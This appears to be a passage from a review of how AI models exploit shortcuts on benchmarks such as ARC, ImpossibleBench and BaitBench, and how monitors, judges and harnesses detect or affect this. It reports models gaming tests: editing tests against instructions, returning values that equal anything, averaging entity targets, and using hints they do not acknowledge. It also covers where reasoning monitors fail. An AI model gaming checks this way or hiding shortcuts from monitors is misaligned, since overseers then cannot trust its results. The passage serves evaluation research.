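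Kimi's results also suggest that the standard question can understate what a model has worked out. Kimi wrote a working program slightly more often than it drew a correct grid, even though the program had to be right on hundreds of examples. It probably found the rule for some tasks but made a mistake drawing the output.

Because the ARC tasks are public, Beger and colleagues also made 50 new ones by hand, called P-ARC. Accuracy ranged from 17% for Kimi to 64% for Claude on the standard question, and from 1% for MiniMax to 8% for Claude on all five uses together. Writing the program was the hardest part for every model, with success rates of 6% to 25%. With only 50 tasks and two runs, the differences between models on all five uses are too small to mean much.

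The drop in scores from ARC to P-ARC doesn't measure how much the models gained from having seen the ARC tasks, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. Beger et al. estimate that the new tasks are harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2, but they didn't run a formal study with people. They showed each task to a few colleagues, usually two or three, and kept it if at least one produced the right output, with more than one attempt allowed.

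### Five hurdles are harder than one

The scores in the table drop partly because a score that requires five successes tends to be lower than a score that requires one.

Beger and colleagues calculate an independence baseline, the score to expect if errors on the five uses were independent. It is the product of the five separate success rates, which for Gemini is

0.792 × 0.759 × 0.880 × 0.858 × 0.882 ≈ 0.40.

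Gemini passed all five uses on 58.2% of the tasks. Every model beat its baseline on the ARC tasks by 7 to 19 points, which is expected if some tasks are easier than others regardless of the question.

But the baseline doesn't establish how much of the drop comes from changing the use. A model's score on all five uses can't exceed its lowest score on any one of them, which for Claude was 66.8%. Claude scored 29 points below that, so it must have failed different uses on different tasks. Those failures could reflect gaps in what Claude can do with particular rules, or occasional slips that would also appear if it were asked the same question five times. When Mondorf and colleagues required ten correct grids per task instead of one, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell by 40 points, even though the use stayed the same.

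To separate the two explanations, Beger and colleagues compared asking about different uses with asking about a single use repeatedly, keeping the number of questions equal. They chose 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five uses, excluding those with very simple rules, and asked it each question ten times. At least one failure appeared in 25.5% of trials with one question about each of the five uses, compared with 20.2% of trials with five repeats of a typical single use.

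They describe this result as the central practical argument for testing several uses, but the evidence is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.030), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5 points, and the experiment covers only one model and 20 tasks. Repetition alone found about four-fifths as many failures. Most of the difference comes from the generation question. Without it, the two rates were 15.0% and 14.4%.

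The choice of tasks could also have hidden part of the effect. If GPT-5.4 could write a program for some rule but always misclassified pairs, the initial screening would have excluded that task from the comparison. Repeating the experiment on tasks where the model had passed only the standard question would better test whether other uses reveal something new.

### When a model contradicts its own program

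A more direct check is to run a model's program on the grids from its other answers and see whether the program's outputs agree with those answers. The program should turn the input into the output for every pair the model generated or called valid. When the model was given an output and proposed an input, the program should turn that input into the given output.

Beger and colleagues did this for programs that were right on the task's demonstrations and test input. On the ARC tasks, the model's other answer agreed with the program 99.1% of the time when that answer was right, but only 21.1% of the time when it was wrong. The corresponding figures for P-ARC were 94.0% and 17.1%, based on far fewer cases.

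Low agreement on wrong answers is expected, since a correct program disagrees with all of them. The 21.1% comes from programs that fit the original examples but differ from the verifier on some other grid. In those cases, the model seems to have consistently used an unintended rule, as it would with a shortcut. In the other 78.9%, it contradicted its own program.

The average also combines very different results. The next table is calculated from the study's counts for the five models.

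| Use | Wrong answers despite a program that fitted the examples | Share that agreed with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 1,061 | 5% |
| Generate | 472 | 37% |
| Invert | 299 | 52% |

A consistent unintended rule could explain about half of the wrong inversions but almost none of the wrong classifications. Some of the inversions and generated pairs marked wrong may have been correct. Beger and colleagues checked the verifiers only on original and generated examples, so a verifier may give the wrong result on an unusual input that a model proposes.

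Once a model had a program that fitted the examples, it got only 7% of classifications, 10% of inversions and 16% of generated pairs wrong. Beger and colleagues conclude that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly. This is true of the models' mistakes, but only about 7% of all answers from models with a fitting program were both wrong and inconsistent with that program.

The programs also give a rough estimate of how often models find an unintended rule. About 2,950 of the 4,000 programs were right on the original examples, but only about 2,730 of these were also right on the generated ones. So roughly 7% of the programs that would have passed an ordinary ARC task had a fault that didn't show up on the original examples. The true share of unintended rules could be higher, because a shortcut that works on everything ARC-GEN produces would pass both checks.

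Unreliable application seems to be the more common problem. In another experiment, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 ten new sets of questions for each of the 20 tasks it had passed. They ran its original programs on up to 10,000 more examples instead of asking for new programs, and every program kept passing. GPT-5.4 still failed at least one other question in 30% of the sets, with failures on 15 of the 20 tasks. Its programs captured the rule, so a general inability to find the rule can't explain these failures. But like Qwen on ConceptARC-100, it had to infer the rule again each time, so it may sometimes have used a shortcut.

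Other research supports the distinction between having a rule and applying it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports that models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on but much less accurate on longer ones. Explicit descriptions of the rule did not make models follow it reliably.

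In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) object to the Potemkin label because, they argue, a language model contains many mechanisms of uneven quality that can compete to determine an answer. In a study they cite, a model failed almost every time at balancing parentheses, but strengthening its more reliable mechanisms raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether the right mechanism is missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden. Their argument also applies to PotARCin, although a working program is good evidence that the model could find the rule.

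### Low effort, rival rules and easy answers

Beger and colleagues generally used low reasoning effort to save money, and more reasoning might raise the scores considerably. When they turned off Claude's thinking budget, its score on all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. They didn't test higher settings, and the study doesn't include the stronger models released since. The results also vary between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 tasks passed in both.

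PotARCin has no human scores either. Many people who can solve an ARC task can't write a Python program, and nobody has measured how often they would succeed at the other four uses. Without that comparison, the gap between models' scores on the standard question and on all five uses can't show that models misunderstand rules in ways that people don't.

Some pairs that the benchmark labels false are valid under another rule that fits the demonstrations. In the earlier row task, a verifier for "take the middle cell" would reject a pair in which 7 3 9 becomes 7, but a solver that had inferred "take the middle-sized number" would reasonably accept it. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier tests of whether models recover a rule for not verifying that the examples fit only one rule. A model may therefore misclassify a pair because the task is ambiguous, not because it can't use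 its own rule.

The generation question, by contrast, can be too easy. Beger and colleagues observed that models often give the simplest valid answer they can. In the row-colour task, a pair with every grey cell on the left of the input and an all-red output would pass, although it uses only one of the three colours. Some generated pairs also matched examples in ARC-GEN's stored set, which a model might have seen in training. Excluding these matches lowered scores by 3 to 8 points.

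Inversion may have a loophole too. If the rule is to extend each line to the edge of the grid, a verifier would probably leave the output grid unchanged, because its lines already reach the edge. A model could then pass by submitting the output it was given as the input, which would be specification gaming on a test meant to detect shallow understanding. Requiring the two grids to differ, as the generation question already does, would close this loophole.

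## Planting shortcuts and inspecting the reasoning

Testers of rule induction can use a program to apply the intended rule to any new input. Researchers who study coding, mathematics or science questions rarely have such a program, so they have developed other ways to detect shortcuts. Some plant a shortcut whose effects they know in advance, and others examine how the model reached its answer. Both approaches could work on rule-induction tasks, though some methods would need substantial changes.

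### Tasks that no honest answer can pass

When a model passes an ordinary benchmark, a tester who suspects a shortcut has to work out what the model did. Planting a shortcut removes much of this guesswork, because the tester knows what exploiting it looks like and can design the task so that honest work gives a different result.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks that can't be passed without a shortcut. Each task has a written description and a set of tests, which a language model altered to contradict the description. In the "one-off" version, one expected value changes, so a function that should return 4 for some input has to return 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds the false one, so the function has to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The prompt tells the model being tested to follow the description and to stop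 and report any flawed test. A program that follows the description fails the tests, so any program that passes must violate the description.

An altered test might still accept a correct program, which it is meant to reject. To check for this in tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, Zhong and colleagues ran the known fix and an empty fix against the altered tests and removed any task that either fix passed. This eliminated 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do the same for the programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, which have no standard solutions.

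GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote a value that counts as equal to any text, or a function that counts its calls and changes its answer the second time. GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest, while o3's fell only to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could hand a faulty task back to a person. A pass therefore proves that the program breaks the specification, but the model might not have broken it if it had an easy way to decline.

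A version of the train tasks with no valid rule would be easy to build. The tester adds two trains with identical cars and labels one eastbound and the other westbound. Any rule based only on the cars' attributes gives both trains the same label and so mislabels one. An answer can pass the extensional check only by using the names of trains or cars, so every pass is a shortcut and the tester doesn't need a renamed copy. The prompt would have to let the solver report that no rule exists. Such tasks would measure how readily a model lists labels when induction fails, but not which rule it chooses when several fit.

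### Shortcuts that a model can ignore

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in tasks that the agent could also do honestly. The agent gets a table of data and must write a program that predicts a target value. It can score its program on a public test set as often as it likes, but never sees a second, held-out set where the shortcut doesn't work.

In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and its target is

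y = β·x + b + noise,

where x is the row's 50 features, β is a fixed list of weights, and b is an offset that is the same for every row of that entity. The features account for about 40% of the variance in the target, the offset for 40% and the noise for 20%. An honest program can learn β but can't predict b from the features, so at best it leaves 60% of the variance unexplained. The shortcut is to average the targets of the four training rows from the same entity. This leaves only about 25%, made up of the row's own noise (20%) and the noise in the average (20% / 4). The held-out set contains only new entities, so a program that relies entirely on this lookup explains nothing there.

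In a second task, the training data includes planted near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no program can be expected to beat 50% without a shortcut, and the agent should say so.

Two language models judged each run and found reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. The rate was 82.5% for the entity task, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. Among the seven agents, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low figure is misleading because over half of its runs recorded no experiments. Its rate was 46.8% in the runs that did.

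The 57.1% mixes clear gaming with behaviour that is easier to defend. In half of the runs, the model was told to get the lowest error on the public set without using that set's answers, but it wasn't told that its program should work for new entities. A data analyst could reasonably average an entity's past values under those instructions. The other half are better evidence of gaming, because the model was asked for valid work and warned against duplication and entity overlap. The rate in those runs was still 54.0%, only 6.2 points lower than without the warning. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, which accounted for much of the drop. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, although that could be chance.

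The warning also changed how agents described their work. Prasad and colleagues matched runs in which the same agent hacked the same task with and without the warning. The agent explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity but submitted it anyway in 9.7% of runs without the warning and 26.5% of runs with it.

A tester could write demonstrations that fit both the intended rule and a planted one, then use hidden test inputs on which the two rules give different outputs. Because the tester would know each rule's output in advance, a wrong answer could indicate that the solver used the planted rule. However, a natural rival such as the long-car rule would be a reasonable reading of the demonstrations, so the planted rule should be one that a solver has grounds to reject, such as "the train's number is even".

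### Removing or falsifying a hint

A counterfactual test changes one thing in the prompt and checks whether the answer changes too. *Lie to Me*, the study of 12 open-weight reasoning models, first asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. It then repeated the questions with hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposed answer key, that pointed to a wrong option. A hint counted as influential only if the model changed its answer to the option in the hint.

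This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text, or in about 34% of runs. A judge read the reasoning in each case and decided whether the model had acknowledged the hint's role. The model had done so in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was that the model had chosen the option in a previous conversation.

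Some answers would have changed without any hint. If a model changed its answer on 10% of repeated questions, about a third of those changes would land on the hinted option, because there are three other options. That is about 3% of runs, too few to explain the 34%, but a second run without the hint would have measured this rate directly.

Removing a hint and falsifying it can give different results. Suppose a model can solve a problem but copies the answer from a correct hint instead. If the tester removes the hint, the model solves the problem, and the test misses the copying. If the tester replaces the hint with a wrong one, the model copies the wrong answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses wrong hints for this reason. However, a wrong hint may also mislead a model that solves the problem itself and uses the hint only to check its work.

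In an ARC-style task, the order of the digits can serve as the hint. In the earlier column example, "spread the largest digit" fitted every demonstration, so a tester could give the odd colour a low number in the test input only. This leaves the demonstrations that suggested the shortcut in place, whereas recolouring the whole task would change them. The tester could also attach a wrong output grid labelled as the answer key. A model would almost never produce that exact grid by chance, so even one match would be strong evidence of copying.

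### How early the answer passes

Wang and colleagues also developed a test for shortcuts that a model's reasoning doesn't mention. They assume that exploiting a loophole is easier than solving the task, so a model that does so could give a passing answer long before its written reasoning ends. The method, called TRACE, works as follows:

1. Take a complete response and cut its reasoning at successive points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
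2. At each cut, add a marker that ends the reasoning, so that the model has to answer immediately.
3. Sample several answers (five for mathematics) and calculate the average reward from the verifier.
4. Plot this average against the share of the reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.
5. Flag the response if its area exceeds the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

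Suppose the average rewards at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 for one response, and 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1 for another. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas under the lines of about 0.28 and 0.98. The second response could have passed with almost no reasoning, which suggests that most of its text had little to do with finding the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested this on small models they had trained to exploit planted loopholes. In one mathematics version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. Some models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result.

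They compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of exploitation. The measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that really are shortcuts (P) with the share of shortcuts flagged (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on hinted problems, TRACE came close to 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. TRACE also helped find a loophole that the tester hadn't specified. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by area and had a language model compare the groups, and the language model identified the ID numbers as the leak.

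In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage depends on the kind of shortcut. They re-ran TRACE alongside a text monitor and their own method, which measures how far the model has settled on one answer at each point, whether or not that answer is right. The table gives F1 scores for a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

| Planted shortcut | Text monitor | TRACE | Zhang and colleagues' method |
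|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt states the answer as a professor's opinion; no special training | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| The answer is disguised as a question number; learned in training | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| The verifier also accepts multiples of 5; learned in training | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |

TRACE barely beat the monitor when the hint was new to the model at test time, although its lead was larger with a second model (0.740 versus 0.632). The scores in the first row aren't impressive, because flagging every response would score 0.67 if half of the responses were shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues' method needs no verifier and was about ten times faster than TRACE in this comparison.

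Both methods can wrongly flag an easy question as a case of shortcut use, since a model may be able to answer at once but keep writing. They also require the tester to interrupt the reasoning and force an answer, which developers of closed models often don't allow.

Rule induction poses a more basic problem, because the shortcut may take longer than the intended route. A model might recognise a symmetrical pattern immediately, but turn to a long procedure like o3's, or a list of labels like GPT-5 mini's, only after simpler rules had failed. The response using the intended rule would then have the larger area, and TRACE would flag it instead of the shortcut.

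A better version for rule induction would record which answer the model gives at each cut, not just whether it passes. The tester would make the model answer for an input on which the intended rule and a suspected shortcut give different outputs. The results would show roughly when the model settled on each rule, and whether it switched from one to the other.

### Auditing the worked solution

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) audits the reasoning in science and mathematics solutions as well as the answers. It defines a "solution hack" as a correct answer reached by replacing an essential step with a shortcut that experts would not accept as a way of exercising the skill being tested. An unusual method isn't a hack in itself. The auditor asks whether the shortcut replaced a step that the problem is meant to test, whether it avoided the skill instead of using it,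 and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that it fits some of the conditions.

In a chemistry example, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed the match, but never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). Testing candidates would have been legitimate if the model had ruled out the other salts.

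It can be hard to tell a hack from a legitimate solution, even in the paper's main example. A model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root of the product, tested nearby numbers, and found six primes that gave the product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack, partly because the model only checked that its candidate matched. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer. The solution is a hack only if the problem was meant to test some other technique.

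To build the audit, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions by three frontier models. The experts didn't know which solutions an earlier automatic judge had flagged, and they labelled 35.2% as hacks. The researchers used 180 of the solutions to refine the instructions for a panel of three model judges and kept 120 for testing. The panel decides by majority and doesn't see the reference answer. No model judges its own solutions, so when a panel member produced the solution, the other two must agree.

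The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Part of the rise comes from testing a wider range of models on the harder problems. With only the strongest version of each model, the last two figures fall to 16.1% and 26.3%. These rates also include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition requires a correct one. The share of correct answers that were hacks is more relevant to inflated scores, and it ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the older GPT-4.1.

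In the labelled solutions, the panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, but this doesn't follow for every model. If a fraction p of solutions are hacks, a panel with these error rates flags

0.61p + 0.17(1 − p)

of them. This is less than p only if p is above about 30%. Below that, false alarms outnumber misses and the panel reports too many hacks. The real false-alarm rate is probably lower than 17%, since the labelled set deliberately included extra suspicious solutions, and the panel flagged only 2.2% of textbook solutions. When Ren and colleagues corrected for this sampling with their earlier judge, the estimated rate rose in all three subjects. The rates are therefore probably too low on average, but a low rate for one model could still be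 too high.

A separate experiment supports the claim that shortcuts raise scores. The strictest of four prompts prohibited guessing and searching, and let the model admit it couldn't solve the problem. With that prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of solutions that were both correct and clean fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had come from answers that the panel considered hacks.

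This audit can't be applied to rule induction unchanged, because it treats inferring a general rule from a few cases as a hack. In one flagged solution, a model wrote out the terms 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 of a sequence, noticed that they resemble the whole-number parts of multiples of the golden ratio, and gave that as the formula. That is a failure when the problem requires a proof, but it is what a solver is supposed to do in a rule-induction benchmark. No solver could prove that the demonstrations allow only one answer, because other rules always fit them.

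An auditor of ARC solutions could instead ask whether the model stated a rule, checked it against every demonstration and used it to produce the output. Choosing a grid because it looks plausible, or adding an exception to a rule to fit one demonstration, would count as a shortcut. The auditor would still need to compare the rule with the intended one, since a model can carefully derive and check an unintended rule. The blind labelling and the ban on self-judging would carry over unchanged.

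### How reliable model judges are

Planted shortcuts let researchers measure how many a judge misses. Every pass on an impossible task breaks the specification, so Zhong and colleagues gave model judges transcripts of these passes and counted how many they flagged. The judges caught 86% to 89% on the short LiveCodeBench tasks. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one case that a judge missed, the agent was supposed to make a program prefer new option names over outdated ones. The agent did the opposite, as the false test required, and justified this as "backward compatibility".

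Judges detect more reward hacks when they can compare attempts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested judges on 517 human-checked coding transcripts. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the hacks when it saw each transcript alone and 63% when it saw several together. For rule induction, a judge could read several models' solutions to the same task together, which might make a rule about digits stand out among rules about shapes.

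Agreement between judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The two judges in BaitBench agreed on 93.6% of runs, for a kappa of 0.87, but kappa was only 0.52 on the coin-flip task, where they differed over how much of a lucky score to tolerate. Prasad and colleagues also compared the judges with human labels, mostly on cases chosen for their difficulty. When the judges agreed with each other, they matched the human label in 18 of 23 cases. The sample is small, but it shows that two models can make the same mistake.

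The question a judge is asked can affect the results as much as the judge's ability. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. With a search for telltale phrases, the reasoning was classified as acknowledging the hint in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of language models for the remaining cases raised the rate to 82.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4 alone, the rate was 69.7%.

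The gap was widest for hints attributed to a professor, at 97.3% for the phrase search with the panel and 53.9% for Sonnet. Kappa was only 0.06, so the two methods agreed barely more than by chance. The phrase search accepted any mention of the professor, but Sonnet's instructions required the hint to have been a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the models by one method and seventh by the other. Someone judging ARC solutions would also have to decide whether a mention is enough, because a model can mention that one colour has the highest number without using that fact.

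### Missing reasoning and artificial cases

If a model copies an answer from a disguised ID number but writes an ordinary derivation, a perfect reader still can't detect the copying from the text. Training a model against a monitor can make its written reasoning even less informative, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists how much of this pressure is tolerable as an open question. Counterfactual tests and forced early answers don't require the text to mention the shortcut, so they are a useful check on any audit of the text.

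A tester who plants a shortcut knows what to look for, but the planted cases may not resemble natural ones. For example, a prompt that supplies the answer is a much stronger temptation than a faint regularity in the demonstrations. Whether agents cheat also depends heavily on the setting. Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues ran five agents on an existing open-source project in which agents improve the training of a language model. They found no clear cheating, even after they added pressure and unrealistic targets. In a similar project, they removed the rules against specific cheats, and agents cheated in four of five runs.

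A model's rate of taking shortcuts on an ordinary benchmark can't be estimated from its rate on planted ones alone, because the ordinary rate also depends on how many shortcuts the tasks contain and how easily the model finds them. Planted tasks are more useful for calibrating a detector. If a judge misses half of the planted digit rules in a set of ARC-style tasks, its count for the original tasks is probably too low. Any correction to that count would be uncertain, because unplanted shortcuts may be harder to recognise.

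## Hidden test sets, interactive tasks and scores for efficiency

A benchmark's designer can also make shortcuts less useful in advance by hiding the tasks, limiting the resources a solver may use, or changing what earns points. The ARC series has used all three methods. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes each version as a response to limitations that progress on the previous one had revealed.

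### What each version changed

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 (2019) to resist memorisation. Each task had its own rule, so a solver couldn't look up a stored answer, and a few demonstrations were too little data for ordinary statistical learning. But this design didn't prevent brute-force search. According to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations, and this approach dominated for three more years.

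Brute-force search can find the intended rule, so it isn't always a shortcut in the sense used here. Chollet objects that it doesn't demonstrate efficient learning. Testing many candidate rules also makes coincidental fits more likely, as happened with the irrelevant train features.

ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the grids but used rules with several interacting steps. People need about 300 seconds for a typical task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. Blind search takes much more computation when rules are longer. With 100 possible operations, there are a million three-step programs and a trillion six-step ones. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved only 24% of the private tasks.

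Longer rules were less effective against the other threat, training on huge numbers of similar tasks. ARC Prize believes this happened with both earlier versions. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) therefore replaced the fixed demonstrations with games that the solver has to explore.

### What secrecy protects against

ARC Prize's testing policy divides the tasks into three sets. Anyone can download the public tasks and train on them. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models, so it has to send them to the companies that run those models. The companies must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time. It scores the contest on the private set, which only a few trusted parties can access.

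A hidden set prevents a solver from storing the answers and developers from adjusting a system until it passes those particular tasks. But a model can still learn the format and the kinds of rule common in ARC, which is why practice on generated tasks could raise scores on private ones too.

Hiding the test set also doesn't stop a solver from passing with an unintended rule, such as picking the highest digit, because such a rule can happen to work on tasks that neither the solver nor its developer has seen.

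ARC Prize monitors the difference between public and semi-private scores, because a narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This check only works if the relative difficulty of the two sets is known. For ARC-AGI-3, the testing policy says the public games are harder, while the technical report says the private ones are much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the technical report. ARC Prize may have changed its view after testing later models, but it's unclear what gap to expect from a model that hasn't overfitted.

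ARC-AGI-3 also makes the public tasks less useful for training. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The hidden games also share few mechanics with the public ones. ARC Prize keeps public scores off its official leaderboard, and it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A company could still invent thousands of varied games and train on those.

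### Limits on cost and attempts

Spending more to run a model often raises its score. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that the preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per task. A system that had the same model repeatedly propose and revise its answers scored 54%, at about $30 per task.

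Neither result shows whether the extra money paid for brute force or more careful checking. Readers can't tell which from a score alone, so ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots score against cost. The ARC-AGI-2 contest is stricter and limits computing to $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

ARC Prize's policy limits each semi-private run of a commercial model to $10,000, but some of its 2026 runs cost over $40,000. Although the limit may have become impractical for long games, it no longer restricts how much search a company can buy.

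A limit on attempts prevents a solver from submitting every output it can think of, but even two attempts can conceal a shortcut. In the earlier row task, a solver could submit the middle cell first and the middle-sized number second, and get full marks without knowing which rule was intended.

### Games without stated goals

In ARC-AGI-3, the solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. The prompt contains an instruction to win the game but no explanation of the controls or of what counts as winning, so the solver has to discover both by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

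The interactive format removes one source of ambiguity in the older tasks. A solver that is deciding between two rules can try a move for which they predict different results, whereas in ARC-AGI-1 it has only the demonstrations it is given. But a solver can still game the specification, because the program ends a level when the solver meets the win condition, even by luck or through a bug.

ARC Prize therefore tested the games with random play. It required that a million random steps produce no win on each level after the introductory one, and set a general threshold of one random win in 10,000. Introductory levels can be easier, and random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, about once in 355 attempts. To check that games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve two of them. If that program was less than half as long as two separate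 solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

### Scoring the number of actions

An early preview of ARC-AGI-3 ranked entries by the number of levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. A solver could take up to 96,000 steps in a game (*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, 2025). The top two entries relied on trying as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination. The winner was a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture.

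The final version makes this strategy nearly worthless. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the solver needs a, the score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

For a level that takes a person 20 actions, the scores would be:

| Solver's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% |

In practice, ARC Prize stops a solver after five times the human number of actions, since it could earn very little by continuing.

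Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A solver that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%, however quickly it finishes them. If it takes twice as many actions as a person on each, it scores 10%.

The limit of 1.15 is partly a guard against exploits. If a solver found a bug that completed the 20-action level in two moves, that level would score 10,000% without the limit and dominate the average. With the limit, it scores 132% by the formula, although the technical report's text gives the maximum as 115%. The exploit still earns full credit in either case, because scoring by actions penalises trial and error but not a short unintended route to the win condition.

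A score based on action counts doesn't penalise search inside the model, because reasoning steps don't count as actions. A model that has worked out how a game behaves can try thousands of moves in its reasoning and play only the best. That is a reasonable way to play, but a model that takes few actions may still have used a lot of computation.

Ten people tried each game, and the human baseline for a level comes from the median performer, counting only those who completed it. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48%, so a score of 100% is well above average human play.

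### The dispute over the harness

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the model's replies from one move to the next, but not the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that losing this reasoning had made its models look much worse than they were.

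GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but the harness discarded its private reasoning, so it had to work out the game again before every action. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest moves. OpenAI changed the settings to keep the private reasoning and to replace the discarded history with a summary, which it calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work this way and runs them like this in its products, so a test without these settings measures something few users would encounter.

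ARC Prize wanted every model to face the same minimal setup, so that differences in score would reflect the models. It also had reason to distrust elaborate harnesses, because the gains they produce are largely due to the people who wrote them and may not carry over to new games. On one public game, a harness that researchers had built while studying three other games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

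That second argument doesn't apply well to OpenAI's settings, which contain no strategies for these games. The human testers also remembered their thinking from a moment earlier, so retained reasoning arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. The argument for a common setup is stronger, because companies manage memory differently, and a test that lets each model use its own company's system compares products as well as models.

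ARC Prize now reports both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives results for the semi-private games with the standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter" that uses the company's own memory features:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
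| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Astra's score depended heavily on how much it could reason before each move with the standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". Much of the reasoning in the standard runs probably went into recovering what the model had already worked out. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, so the adapter's advantage didn't come from more search.

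The choice of harness can make progress look larger than it was. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many people compared this with Sol's 7.8%. But as Constantin points out, Sol's figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement for two models released within months of each other.

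### Scores in December 2026

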